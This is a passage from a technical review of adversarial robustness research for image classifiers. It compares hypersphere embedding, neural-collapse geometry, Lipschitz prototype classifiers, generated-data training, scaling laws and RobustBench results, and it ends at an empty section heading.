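Pang and colleagues report AutoAttack results for networks with hypersphere embedding, but none for a network trained in the same way without it. With the method, WRN-34-10 had 86.25% clean and 53.16% robust accuracy, and WRN-34-20, which is twice as wide, had 85.14% and 53.74%.

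The 53.16% is not directly comparable with the earlier results either. It is higher than the 52.54% accuracy under PGD in the main comparison, so the AutoAttack tests probably used a different, slightly more robust network. Pang and colleagues specify a weight decay of 5 × 10^−4 for the AutoAttack tests. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update, and developers often treat its strength as a minor detail.

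*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), by most of the researchers who proposed hypersphere embedding, shows how much weight decay matters. Retraining the TRADES network with a weight decay of 5 × 10^−4 instead of 2 × 10^−4, and no other changes, raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.08% to an average of 54.28% over five runs. Clean accuracy rose from 84.92% to 85.45%. The gain in robust accuracy is about as large as the one hypersphere embedding seems to bring to PGD training under the strongest attacks.

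RobustBench has entries from three of the papers for the same architecture, WRN-34-20, all trained without extra pictures.

| Entry | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| *Bag of Tricks* | 86.43% | 54.39% |
| hypersphere embedding | 85.14% | 53.74% |
| early stopping (Rice and colleagues) | 85.34% | 53.42% |

The network with hypersphere embedding is 0.3 points more robust than the early-stopped one and slightly less accurate on clean images. When TRADES was retrained several times, changing only the random seed, the standard deviation between runs was 0.1 to 0.2 points, so a 0.3-point difference between two single networks is weak evidence of an improvement. The *Bag of Tricks* network has both the highest robustness and the highest accuracy on clean images.

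These entries do not isolate the effect of hypersphere embedding, because other parts of the training differ too. Rice and colleagues chose the weights by early stopping, while *Bag of Tricks* started from the released code of TRADES and of Rice and colleagues and adjusted the training settings. RobustBench records the architecture and any extra data, but not the weight decay or the learning-rate schedule. Hypersphere embedding might have improved the *Bag of Tricks* network further or made no difference. Measuring its effect would require two networks trained identically except for the three operations.

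### The case for a real gain

Pang and colleagues maintain that hypersphere embedding generally helps, but concede that it suits some training methods better than others. Besides the adaptive attack, they cite adversarial examples transferred from other networks, which networks with hypersphere embedding generally resisted better. They also ran RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted class, so flat probabilities cannot affect it. Under RayS, accuracy on 1,000 test images was 57.8% for WRN-34-10 and 59.0% for WRN-34-20. The larger network ranked first among those trained without additional data in the AutoAttack and RayS rankings of the time.

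The RayS figures also lack a matched baseline, and they are about five points higher than the AutoAttack figures. Croce and colleagues note that RayS tends to overestimate robustness.

For PGD training, a real gain of about one point in robust accuracy remains plausible. Under the adaptive attack, the gain is 0.9 to 1.3 points, and comparing each network's lowest accuracy across all attacks gives a gain of 1.3 points. The true gain could be somewhat larger, because the adaptive attack used a suitable scale on the hypersphere network, but nobody searched for the best scale on the ordinary one. For TRADES and logit pairing, there is no gain in robust accuracy under the strongest attacks in the paper.

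The claim that hypersphere embedding shortens training needs the same caution, because it is based on tests with 20-step PGD. The gains for the faster methods on CIFAR-10 were also measured only with PGD. Under 50-step PGD, hypersphere embedding raised accuracy from 46.40% to 52.55% with Fast adversarial training and from 46.14% to 50.98% with Free training.

The largest reported gains, 6.7 to 8.5 points on ImageNet, were measured against 50-step PGD, and the only other white-box test there used ten-step PGD. Flat probabilities should be a worse problem on ImageNet because it has a thousand classes. If the attack used cosines without the scale there too, even a perfect network with evenly spread class weights would give the true class a probability of only about 0.3%. Only a tiny share of the attack's gradient would then push the image towards a nearby wrong class. The ImageNet gain may therefore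 shrink even more than the CIFAR-10 gain under an attack that includes the scale, but Pang and colleagues report no such test.

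## Class geometry and robustness since 2020

Pang and colleagues reported no AutoAttack results for two networks that differed only in hypersphere embedding. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-Based Regularizations* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023), a direct successor, comes close to that comparison. Its method keeps the normalised features and class weights, drops the margin, and adds two penalties on angles to PGD training.

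### Two penalties on angles

Their method, Angular-AT, minimises

cross-entropy + 0.55 × θ² + 0.48 × (average over classes of the highest cosine with another class).

The cross-entropy is calculated on the attacked image, with a scale of 15. The angle θ, in radians, is between the attacked image's features and the weight vector of its true class.

The θ² term pulls features towards their class even when the classifier is right. Suppose there are ten evenly spaced classes and an attacked image's features lie 30° from the correct weight vector, in the direction of one other class. The correct class still has a probability above 0.99, so rotating the features back lowers the cross-entropy by only about 0.02 per radian, while it lowers the θ² term by about 0.58.

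The last term pushes apart the weight vectors of neighbouring classes. Fakorede and colleagues took the idea from the Tammes problem of placing points on a sphere so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the term reaches its minimum of −1/9 when the weight vectors are evenly spaced.

The table gives their results at a perturbation budget of 0.031, with WRN-34-10 for CIFAR-10 and the smaller ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100. "HE" stands for hypersphere embedding.

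| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD, 20 steps | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.28% | 55.96% | 51.80% | 23.89% |
| PGD training + HE | 86.19% | 59.36% | 51.65% | 23.55% |
| TRADES | 84.62% | 56.48% | 53.06% | 24.65% |
| TRADES + HE | 82.98% | 61.34% | 52.11% | 24.10% |
| Angular-AT | 86.52% | 64.01% | 52.69% | 25.32% |

Under AutoAttack, hypersphere embedding lowered robust accuracy in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.0 points. This makes the one-point gain that seemed plausible for PGD training less likely. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because several baseline figures equal those of Pang and colleagues to two decimal places and may not come from new training runs.

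Angular-AT leads by a wide margin under PGD. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy is 0.4 points lower than that of TRADES on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 points higher on CIFAR-100. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 1.9 points higher. Fakorede and colleagues did not use AutoAttack on a third dataset, TinyImageNet.

Flat probabilities probably explain much of Angular-AT's lead under PGD, since Fakorede and colleagues also define the network's output as the softmax of unscaled cosines. They ran a second 20-step attack using Carlini and Wagner's loss, which compares logits directly, instead of cross-entropy. Switching the loss lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for the ordinary PGD-trained network and by 7.8 points for the Angular-AT network.

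They also trained CIFAR-10 networks with each penalty separately.

| Loss | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| normalised cross-entropy | 62.34% | 50.97% |
| with the θ² term | 61.52% | 53.10% |
| with the separation term | 63.37% | 51.15% |
| with both | 63.28% | 52.69% |

The θ² term raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.1 points but lowered it under PGD. The separation term raised accuracy by 0.2 points on its own, which is within the variation between runs, and lowered it by 0.4 when combined with the θ² term. Using a term to space the classes evenly therefore brought no measurable gain in robustness, possibly because networks tend to space them evenly without it.

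### Neural collapse in undefended networks

Developers often continue training after a network has stopped making errors on the training pictures, because the loss can still fall. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this late phase in three kinds of network on seven datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used ordinary cross-entropy and no defence. Four changes appeared together, which they named neural collapse:

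- The feature vectors of each class gather at their average, the class mean.
- Measured from the average of all features, the class means approach equal lengths and equal angles. With C classes, the cosine between any two approaches −1/(C − 1).
- The last layer's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
- The network returns the class whose mean is nearest to the feature vector.

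The class means therefore form the same arrangement that Pang, Du and Zhu imposed in 2018 by fixing the class centres. Papyan and colleagues also proved that the last two properties follow from the first two if the last layer is the best linear classifier for its features.

They argue that the arrangement makes networks more robust. To test this, they ran the DeepFool attack on 100 test images per network and divided the length of the successful change by the length of the image. Between the first pass without training errors and the last pass, this ratio rose by 0.025 in the median network and by 0.245 on average. Given the gap between these two figures, fewer than half of the 21 networks must account for about 95% of the total rise.

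DeepFool finds a change that fools the network but may not be the smallest one, so these lengths could overstate robustness. The learning rate also fell during training, so the rise in robustness may have causes other than the geometry. The improvement is small in practice, since multi-step attacks still reduce ordinary networks to almost zero accuracy at the usual perturbation sizes.

Ordinary training often stops short of full collapse. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured the effective rank of the class means, roughly the number of directions over which they spread. For 100 evenly spaced classes, it is 99. Networks trained on CIFAR-100 reached 57.1 with cross-entropy, 96.2 with NormFace, and 99.0 with two new losses that, like NormFace, normalise features and weights. The new losses compare each class's weight vector with all the images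 in a batch, instead of each image with all the classes.

Koromilas and colleagues tested robustness on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted images. Mean corruption error, which measures errors relative to a reference network, was 80.1% with cross-entropy, 79.2% with a method that fixes evenly spaced class weights in advance, 77.8% with NormFace, and 77.6% and 77.8% with the two new losses. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came with normalisation, and the new losses' more exact class arrangement added at most 0.2 percentage points. Robustness to corruptions is also weak evidence of robustness to deliberate attacks.

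### Attacks on the collapsed arrangement

In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined how an attack affects the features of a collapsed network. They trained VGG and ResNet-18 networks for 400 epochs, long enough for collapse, and attacked the training images with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. The attack succeeded on every image. Grouped by true class, the features of the attacked images no longer gathered at their class means, and the means were no longer evenly spaced. Random noise of similar size left the arrangement almost unchanged.

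The attack moved the images' features to the positions of other classes. When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by the class the network now assigned them, each group's mean feature vector pointed in nearly the same direction as that class's original mean. They call this "cluster leaping". The features had therefore moved well past the decision boundary, which lies halfway between two class means.

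An untargeted attack sends many more pictures to some classes than to others, which distorts these measurements. Su and colleagues therefore repeated the test with targeted attacks that moved every picture of one class to the next class on the list. The new class means were again equally spaced in angle and close to the original ones, but their lengths differed.

PGD training restored the arrangement. Once the network had reached perfect accuracy on both clean and attacked training images, the clean and attacked features each clustered at class means, and the two sets of means coincided. The attacked features remained more spread out around the means than the clean ones.

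With TRADES, both terms of the loss approached zero, but the spread of features within classes was about ten times as large as after PGD training, for both clean and attacked images. The class means did not become evenly spaced either. The same held on CIFAR-100 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Su and colleagues conclude that robust classification does not require neural collapse.

These measurements are evidence against the geometry causing robustness, since ordinary networks can have it without being robust and TRADES networks can be robust without it. PGD training treats attacked images as labelled training images, so their features may collapse only because the network has been fitted to them for a long time.

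Earlier work had found that collapse in ordinary networks does not carry over to the test set, and Su and colleagues found that test-set collapse was even weaker after robust training. Their robust networks had also overfitted, with less than 40% accuracy on attacked test images. Late in PGD training, this accuracy rose somewhat while the angles between the test-set class means became less even.

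Su and colleagues built simple classifiers from the early layers of ordinary networks, assigning each picture to the class with the nearest mean in that layer. These classifiers had about 40% accuracy on adversarial examples that fooled the whole network. This does not show that they would work as a defence, because the attack had targeted the network's final output. An attacker who knew about the early-layer classifier would attack its distances instead, as Tramèr and colleagues did with the centre loss.

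### Curved feature spaces

Another way to change the geometry is to replace the space the features lie in. In *Curvature Under Attack in hZACH-ViT* (2026), Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero compared four options for the last layer of a small vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a set of patches. One was linear, and the other three compared features with one learned point per class, respectively in flat space, on a sphere, and in a Poincaré ball.

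The Poincaré ball is a model of hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. A gap of the same size in the ball represents a longer distance nearer the edge, which is infinitely far from the centre. Researchers use hyperbolic space for hierarchical data because the number of nodes in a tree can also grow exponentially with depth.

The networks were trained on 50 images per class from three medical datasets, without adversarial training. The table gives the attack success rate at 4/255, measured on images that all four networks classified correctly. The attack took 20 steps from three random starts with each of two losses, cross-entropy and the difference-of-logits ratio, and kept the worst result. The clean score is the F1 score averaged over classes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

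| Last layer | BloodMNIST | DermaMNIST | OrganAMNIST | OrganAMNIST, clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 96.9% | 98.3% | 99.3% | 0.506 |
| flat, class points | 96.4% | 97.7% | 98.1% | 0.518 |
| sphere | 94.8% | 98.3% | 98.7% | 0.489 |
| Poincaré ball | 93.6% | 96.3% | 89.4% | 0.405 |

Putting the features on a sphere made almost no difference, which fits the earlier evidence that normalisation needs adversarial training. The Poincaré ball seemed to help on OrganAMNIST, but it gave the lowest clean score on every dataset.

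Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero then retrained the Poincaré networks with a tenth of the curvature. The space was still hyperbolic, but the attack success rate on OrganAMNIST rose from 89.7% to 99.3%, though on a slightly different set of images. The clean score rose from 0.405 to 0.504.

The likely reason is how the program handles the edge of the ball. A feature vector exactly on the edge would be infinitely far from any point inside, so the program moves any vector that comes too close back to a fixed limit just inside the edge. At the original curvature, 44% of the clean OrganAMNIST features had reached this limit, where lengthening or shortening a network's raw features hardly moves the point in the ball, and the attack progressed slowly and indirectly. At the lower curvature, no features reached the limit, and the median sensitivity to length was over three thousand times as high.

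This resembles gradient masking, although the pixel gradients never vanished completely. The two sets of networks were trained separately, so the comparison does not prove that the limit alone caused the difference. A further test, on a small number of BloodMNIST pictures, suggests that the choice of space is not enough to stop attacks. The researchers froze the linear network's features and trained only new last layers on them. A ten-step attack then succeeded on 97.5% of pictures with the Poincaré ball and 95.0% with flat class points.

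### Limiting how far features move

None of these geometries limits how far a small change to the pixels can move the features. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, tried to control this movement without adversarial training. They start from the safe distance derived earlier for class centres, which here is ε/L, where ε is how far the features can move without changing the predicted class and L is the largest factor by which the network stretches distances.

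To keep the stretch low, they add random noise to each training picture x to make a neighbour y, and penalise

max( ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L² × ‖x − y‖², 0 ),

where φ(x) is the feature vector of x. They set L to 0.032 and multiply the penalty by 10. On MNIST, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 over 784 pixels, so its length is typically 2.8. The features may then move by 0.032 × 2.8, or about 0.09, before the penalty applies. The method needs only one extra forward pass per batch, far less computation than PGD training.

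Khan and colleagues froze the trained network and fitted different classifiers to its features. Their main choice, generalised learning vector quantisation (GLVQ), stores one example image per class, called a prototype, and assigns each input image to the class whose prototype has the features nearest to its own. GLVQ training adjusts the prototypes' pixels, so people can still view the images that the classifier uses for comparison.

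The best result was on MNIST, where GLVQ with the penalty kept 52.9% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.20, while all the networks trained without the penalty were close to zero. The next table compares GLVQ with and without the penalty on three datasets, including Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The last column gives the average l2 length of the change that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed.

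| Dataset | Noisy pairs that break the limit | Average stretch (limit 0.032) | Clean accuracy, without and with penalty | Change needed, without and with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25% | 0.028 | 97.8%, 98.1% | 1.57, 2.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 0.081 | 79.2%, 76.5% | 0.194, 0.194 |
| Imagenette | 55% | 0.041 | 76.4%, 67.2% | 0.387, 0.414 |

The limit often fails even for the random noise used in training, so ε/L is not a proven safe distance, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge. Raising the penalty's weight from 10 to 100 reduced the share of failures to 40% on CIFAR-10 and 13% on Imagenette, but clean accuracy fell to 67.0% and 30.7%.

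Random noise also misses the directions in which the network stretches distances most, and Goodfellow and colleagues had found that training on it barely helped against FGSM. By comparison, Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained MNIST network kept 93.2% accuracy under a 40-step attack at the larger budget of 0.3.

Khan and colleagues recognise that a small L means little by itself, because shrinking all the features lowers both L and ε. They also found that GLVQ without the penalty was more robust than a linear classifier on the same features. However, they attacked GLVQ through its own loss and the linear classifier through cross-entropy, so the attacks may account for part of the difference.

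In early experiments, the loss that the attacker maximised mistakenly included the Lipschitz penalty. This error made the network look much more robust than it was. It was corrected for the published results, but each attack used only one random start, and a test with AutoAttack was left to future work.

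## More data and larger models, 2018 to 2026

Between 2019 and 2024, the best robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench rose from 59.53% to 73.71%, mainly because developers trained larger networks on far more images. By comparison, none of the class arrangements in the previous section raised accuracy under AutoAttack by more than about two points.

### Why robust learning needs more examples

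A PGD-trained network can fit the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, even under attack, and still reach only 47% robust accuracy on the test images. On MNIST, robust accuracy is similar on the training and test images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) suspected that CIFAR-10 is too small for robust generalization, and proved that a dataset can be too small in this way even for a very simple task.

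In this task each input is a list of d numbers. Inputs of class +1 scatter around a point θ and inputs of class −1 around −θ, with normal noise of standard deviation σ in every number. The length of θ is √d, so a typical entry has size 1, while σ may be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4). The classifier's weight vector w is the average of the training examples after the signs of those from class −1 are reversed. For an input x, the classifier returns the sign of w·x. A single training example is enough for a clean error of 1% or less.

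An attacker with an l-infinity budget ε can shift the score w·x by ε‖w‖₁, as in the linearity argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. When w is estimated from one example, it is mostly noise. This noise largely cancels on a clean input, but an attacker can use every entry. Averaging more examples reduces the noise and therefore ‖w‖₁.

Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ is 1, σ is 5 and ε is 0.25. The table describes the score of an input from class +1, which the classifier classifies correctly if the score is above zero.

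| Training examples | Average clean score | Standard deviation | Most an attacker can subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,600 | 10,200 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 950 | 3,800 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 560 | 2,500 |

When trained on one example, the classifier labels nearly all clean inputs correctly but gets about half of the attacked ones wrong. It labels nearly all inputs of both kinds correctly when trained on ten.

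Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for perturbation budgets ε up to 0.25, a constant times ε²√d examples are enough for a robust error of 1%, where d is the number of values in each input. They also proved that with fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, any learning method has an expected robust error of about 50%, no better than guessing. For a fixed budget, an input with four times as many values needs about twice as many examples, whereas one example is always enough for ordinary learning.

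They also studied a task in which every input number is +1 or −1, much as nearly every MNIST pixel is black or white. Linear classifiers again need many examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds each number back to +1 or −1 needs no more examples than ordinary learning does. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had learned a similar threshold in its first layer.

### Unlabelled pictures

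Collecting more images is easier than labelling them. A robust classifier has to give the same answer for an image and for every slightly changed version of it, and checking this does not require knowing the correct label. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that all the extra examples in the task above can be unlabelled, although their proof requires 72 times as many as with labels.

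Carmon and colleagues then tried this on CIFAR-10, a hand-labelled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images. Most images in the full collection fall outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, so they trained a classifier with an eleventh class for such images and used it to pick 50,000 new images per class, leaving out any that closely resembled a test image. They added these 500,000 images to the original 50,000 and applied robust self-training with TRADES, using labels from an ordinary network.

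RobustBench lists the result at 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy, compared with 84.92% and 53.08% for the original TRADES network. The extra pictures help only when combined with adversarial training. An ordinary network trained on the same 550,000 pictures had 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% under attack.

Labelling the extra pictures made little difference. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, robust accuracy at 4/255 was 75.3% with the 73,000 core training pictures alone. Adding 531,000 more pictures raised it to 86.0% without labels and 86.4% with their true labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result for CIFAR-10, where unlabelled pictures gave over 95% of the improvement that labelled ones did.

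*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) raised the record for training with extra real images to 65.87%. Its smaller network, which had the same design as Carmon and colleagues' network, reached 62.76%, so better training accounts for about half of the gain and a larger network for the rest. Without extra images, the large network reached only 57.14%.

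### Generated pictures

The makers of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew the collection because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced it with artificial pictures. Their best ones came from a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into a new picture, step by step. The method has three stages:

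1. Train a diffusion model and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures.
2. Generate new pictures and let the ordinary classifier label them.
3. Train a robust classifier on both sets, minimising α × (loss on attacked original pictures) + (1 − α) × (loss on attacked generated pictures).

With 100 million generated pictures, this gave 66.10% robust accuracy, slightly more than the 65.87% with real ones.

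The diffusion model was trained on only the original 50,000 pictures, so it is not obvious why its output should help. Gowal and colleagues argue that standard ways of varying a picture, such as cropping it or covering part of it, produce images too close to the original. Generated pictures can fill in the space between the originals, even if they don't look real. Gowal and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the pixels of each class and drew a million extremely blurry pictures from these distributions. Mixing one part of these with four parts of real pictures raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points.

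They list conditions under which generated pictures are sure to help. The classifier that supplies the labels must be accurate, the generator must rarely produce adversarial examples for that classifier, and it must be able to produce the full range of real pictures. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives nearly the same list.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept most of this recipe but used a newer diffusion model. They specified the class of each picture to be generated, so every picture came with a label. For a set of one million pictures, they generated five million and kept the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. For larger sets, they kept every picture. Each training batch contained 20% to 30% original pictures. With 50 million generated pictures, their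 largest network reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy.

Better generated images raised robust accuracy. Researchers measure image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and is lower when quality is higher. A smaller network trained with a million images made in five denoising steps, which had an FID of 35.5, reached 57.78% robust accuracy. Twenty steps lowered the FID to 1.8 and raised robust accuracy to 63.35%.

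### How generated pictures reduce overfitting

Wang and colleagues tested how generated images affect robust overfitting, the drop in robust accuracy on test images late in training. They trained the smaller network for 400 epochs with different numbers of generated images and measured its accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

| Generated pictures | Best point | End of training |
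|---|---|---|
| none | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The decline disappears at around 500,000 pictures. Each pass covers 50,000 pictures however large the set is, so a run of 400 passes covers 20 million. Without generated pictures, the network trains on each original 400 times. When a million generated pictures make up 70% of every batch, it trains on each original 120 times and each generated picture 14 times, so it has less opportunity to memorise them. Accuracy on the training pictures fell as the set grew, while test accuracy rose.

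Wang and colleagues attribute the small gains beyond 500,000 generated pictures to the network's limited capacity. The length of training also matters, because 400 passes use only 14 million generated pictures, however many are available. With 20 million pictures and larger batches, increasing the passes from 400 to 2,400 raised the final robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without generated pictures, longer training had made the network worse.

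Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, set the current record of 73.71% with 300 million pictures from three generators. They mixed in one original picture for every seven generated ones. Another of their networks, trained only on generated pictures, each used once, still reached 71.7%.

The table shows the record at 8/255 over time, using RobustBench figures. The first number in a network's name is its depth in layers, and the second is its width relative to a standard residual network.

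| Source | Added pictures | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 500,000 real | WRN-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| *Uncovering the Limits*, 2020 | real | WRN-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million generated | WRN-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million generated | WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
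| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million generated | WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) finds that the internal features of diffusion models are partly robust. Adversarial training worked better in all the settings tested when the classifier was also trained to align its features with those of a diffusion model.

### Challengers to the record

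Several defences have reached a reported robust accuracy close to the record or above it. One is MeanSparse (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which is added to a network that has already had adversarial training. It is based on the idea that small variations around a feature's average value carry little information about the class but are still useful to an attacker. MeanSparse leaves the weights unchanged and inserts an operation before each activation function. If a value lies within α standard deviations of its average over the training set, the operation replaces it with that average. For example, if the average is 0.2 and α standard deviations equal 0.1, then 0.12 and 0.27 both become 0.2, while 0.35 stays the same.

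Adding MeanSparse to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. But MeanSparse's output is constant for inputs near the average, so it hides part of the gradient, as thermometer encoding did. Athalye and colleagues devised an attack for such cases that uses a smooth substitute for the gradient. It lowers accuracy to 73.10%, below the 73.71% measured without MeanSparse. On another network, MeanSparse appeared to raise robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adapted attack lowered it to 68.94%.

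A defence based on differential equations fared worse. It adds a block to a robust network in which the features evolve towards a stable point, so that small disturbances should die out. Its robust accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, but fell to 64.20% when RobustBench also counted adversarial examples generated against the original network. That is below the 66.56% the original network achieves without the block.

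Diffusion models can also defend a classifier at test time. In diffusion purification, the defender adds noise to each incoming picture and uses a diffusion model to remove it, hoping to remove the attacker's changes too. DiffPure, the best-known version, has a reported robust accuracy of 71.29%. Wang and colleagues point out that purification depends on randomness and requires at least ten times as much computation per picture. They also cite work suggesting that such defences may be vulnerable to examples transferred from other networks and to attacks on the intermediate stages of purification. Adaptive attacks had already weakened two older defences of this kind, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN.

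*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) makes the highest recent claim, 76.63%, without using either method. The network's features are small vectors of length one that rotate over several steps. Each vector turns under the influence of its neighbours, which should bring a disturbed vector back into alignment. Before learning the classes, the network learns to predict one altered version of a picture from another. Without this pretraining it reached 64.98%, and an ordinary residual network with the same pretraining had almost no robustness.

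Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that this figure cannot replace the RobustBench record. Their network's vectors start in random positions, so they used a version of AutoAttack for randomised classifiers, which averages each gradient over 20 runs. Croce and Hein retested nine randomised defences in 2020 and found all of them weaker than reported. The new network's robustness also largely disappears when its vectors have four dimensions instead of two, even though clean accuracy rises. Habibi and colleagues ran gradient-free and transferred attacks to check for masked gradients, but the claim still needs to be tested with an attack designed for the rotating vectors.

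### ImageNet and vision transformers

On ImageNet, where the usual perturbation limit is only 4/255, the record robust accuracy in 2024 was 59.56%. Amini and colleagues report 62.12% after adding MeanSparse. Most of this 2.6-point gain may not be real, because it was measured with standard AutoAttack, which overstated MeanSparse's robustness by 2.2 and 3.1 points on the two CIFAR-10 networks.

Vision transformers have done less well than residual networks on CIFAR-10. The best one on RobustBench, XCiT-L12, has 91.73% clean and 57.58% robust accuracy, while a residual network with 91.23% clean accuracy has 62.54% robust accuracy. Both used extra data. RobustBench lists no transformers trained on millions of generated images, so this comparison is weak evidence of what transformers could achieve.

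### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues trained wide residual networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test pictures:

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 × (1 + FID)^(−0.28) / D^0.23 + 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16.

N is the number of weights in the network, and D is the number of pictures it sees in training. A larger network lowers the first term and more pictures lower the second. Only better pictures lower the third. A straight line converts the loss to robust accuracy:

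accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

The record network has 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, with an average FID of about 1.7. The three terms come to 0.06, 0.07 and 0.56, which gives a predicted accuracy of 73.5%. Its measured accuracy is 73.71%, close to the prediction even though the network was larger than any used in the fit.

Most of the loss is in the third term, so enlarging the network and the training set further would help little. Making both ten times larger would take a hundred times the compute and raise the predicted accuracy to about 78%. However large both became, the predicted accuracy would not exceed about 83% with images of the same quality, or about 90% with perfect images (an FID of zero).

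Getting close to that limit would take far more computation than is practical. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, or 1.4 × 10^21 for the record network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level accuracy would take about 10^30 operations, even with unlimited perfect images. That is roughly 700 million times as many, or 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024.

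The formula was more useful for deciding how to divide a fixed amount of computing between network size and training data. Under the formula, both should grow at about the same rate, and by that standard the network of Wang and colleagues was too large for its data. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computing, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network.

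The 90% ceiling is much less certain than these predictions, because no network in the fit came near it. A second formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to similar data gives an unavoidable loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the ceiling to about 87%. Both formulas also assume the same kind of network and training, so a better method could have a higher ceiling.

### How people do on the attacked pictures

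AutoAttack fooled the record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team classified these attacked pictures and then the unaltered versions. On average, they got about 64% of the attacked ones right. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling for networks.

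Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that many attacked pictures no longer show their original class. Three people and the AI model GPT-4 judged the pictures. A picture counted as valid if one person recognised it with high confidence, or if at least two of the four judges classified it correctly. The other 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, and the rest were too unclear to recognise.

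The match between 90.46% and the ceiling may be partly a coincidence. The pictures are tiny, and the team's accuracy was only 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals, which means they also misclassified a few hundred originals. The sample was also small, with only three people, all of whom know the dataset well. The attacks were aimed at the network, so the figure does not measure how well people would do if an attacker could search for changes that fool them.

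### Whether a fixed budget is the right target

The human study suggests that attacks on a very robust network can change what people see in about 7% of the test images without exceeding the budget of 8/255, which was supposed to be too small to do so. These attacks have to alter shapes and textures that people also rely on, whereas the changes that fool ordinary networks usually look like faint noise. A classifier that agreed with people about the altered images would be marked wrong on them.

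Bartoldson and colleagues therefore call the standard attack flawed and argue that attacks should produce only pictures that still fit their labels. As a first step, they removed the 727 invalid pictures from the test. This raised the record network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. The remaining 17-point gap means that most of the network's errors are still on pictures people can recognise.

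A test built on validity would be harder to run than one with a fixed budget, because people have to judge whether a picture still shows a horse, while a program can check whether a colour value has moved by more than 8/255. The invalid pictures also came from attacks on one network, and attacks on another may make different pictures invalid.

The same problem can affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that looks like something between a horse and a dog after the ten-step PGD attack used in training. Adversarial training still treats "horse" as the correct label.

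## Adversarial training and image generators

An attack on a very robust network can make an image of a horse look partly like a dog. With a much larger perturbation budget, the same procedure can turn a coloured blur into a picture of a dog, so an adversarially trained classifier can also generate images. Researchers have used such classifiers to steer diffusion models, and have also applied adversarial training to image generators.

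### Pictures from a robust classifier

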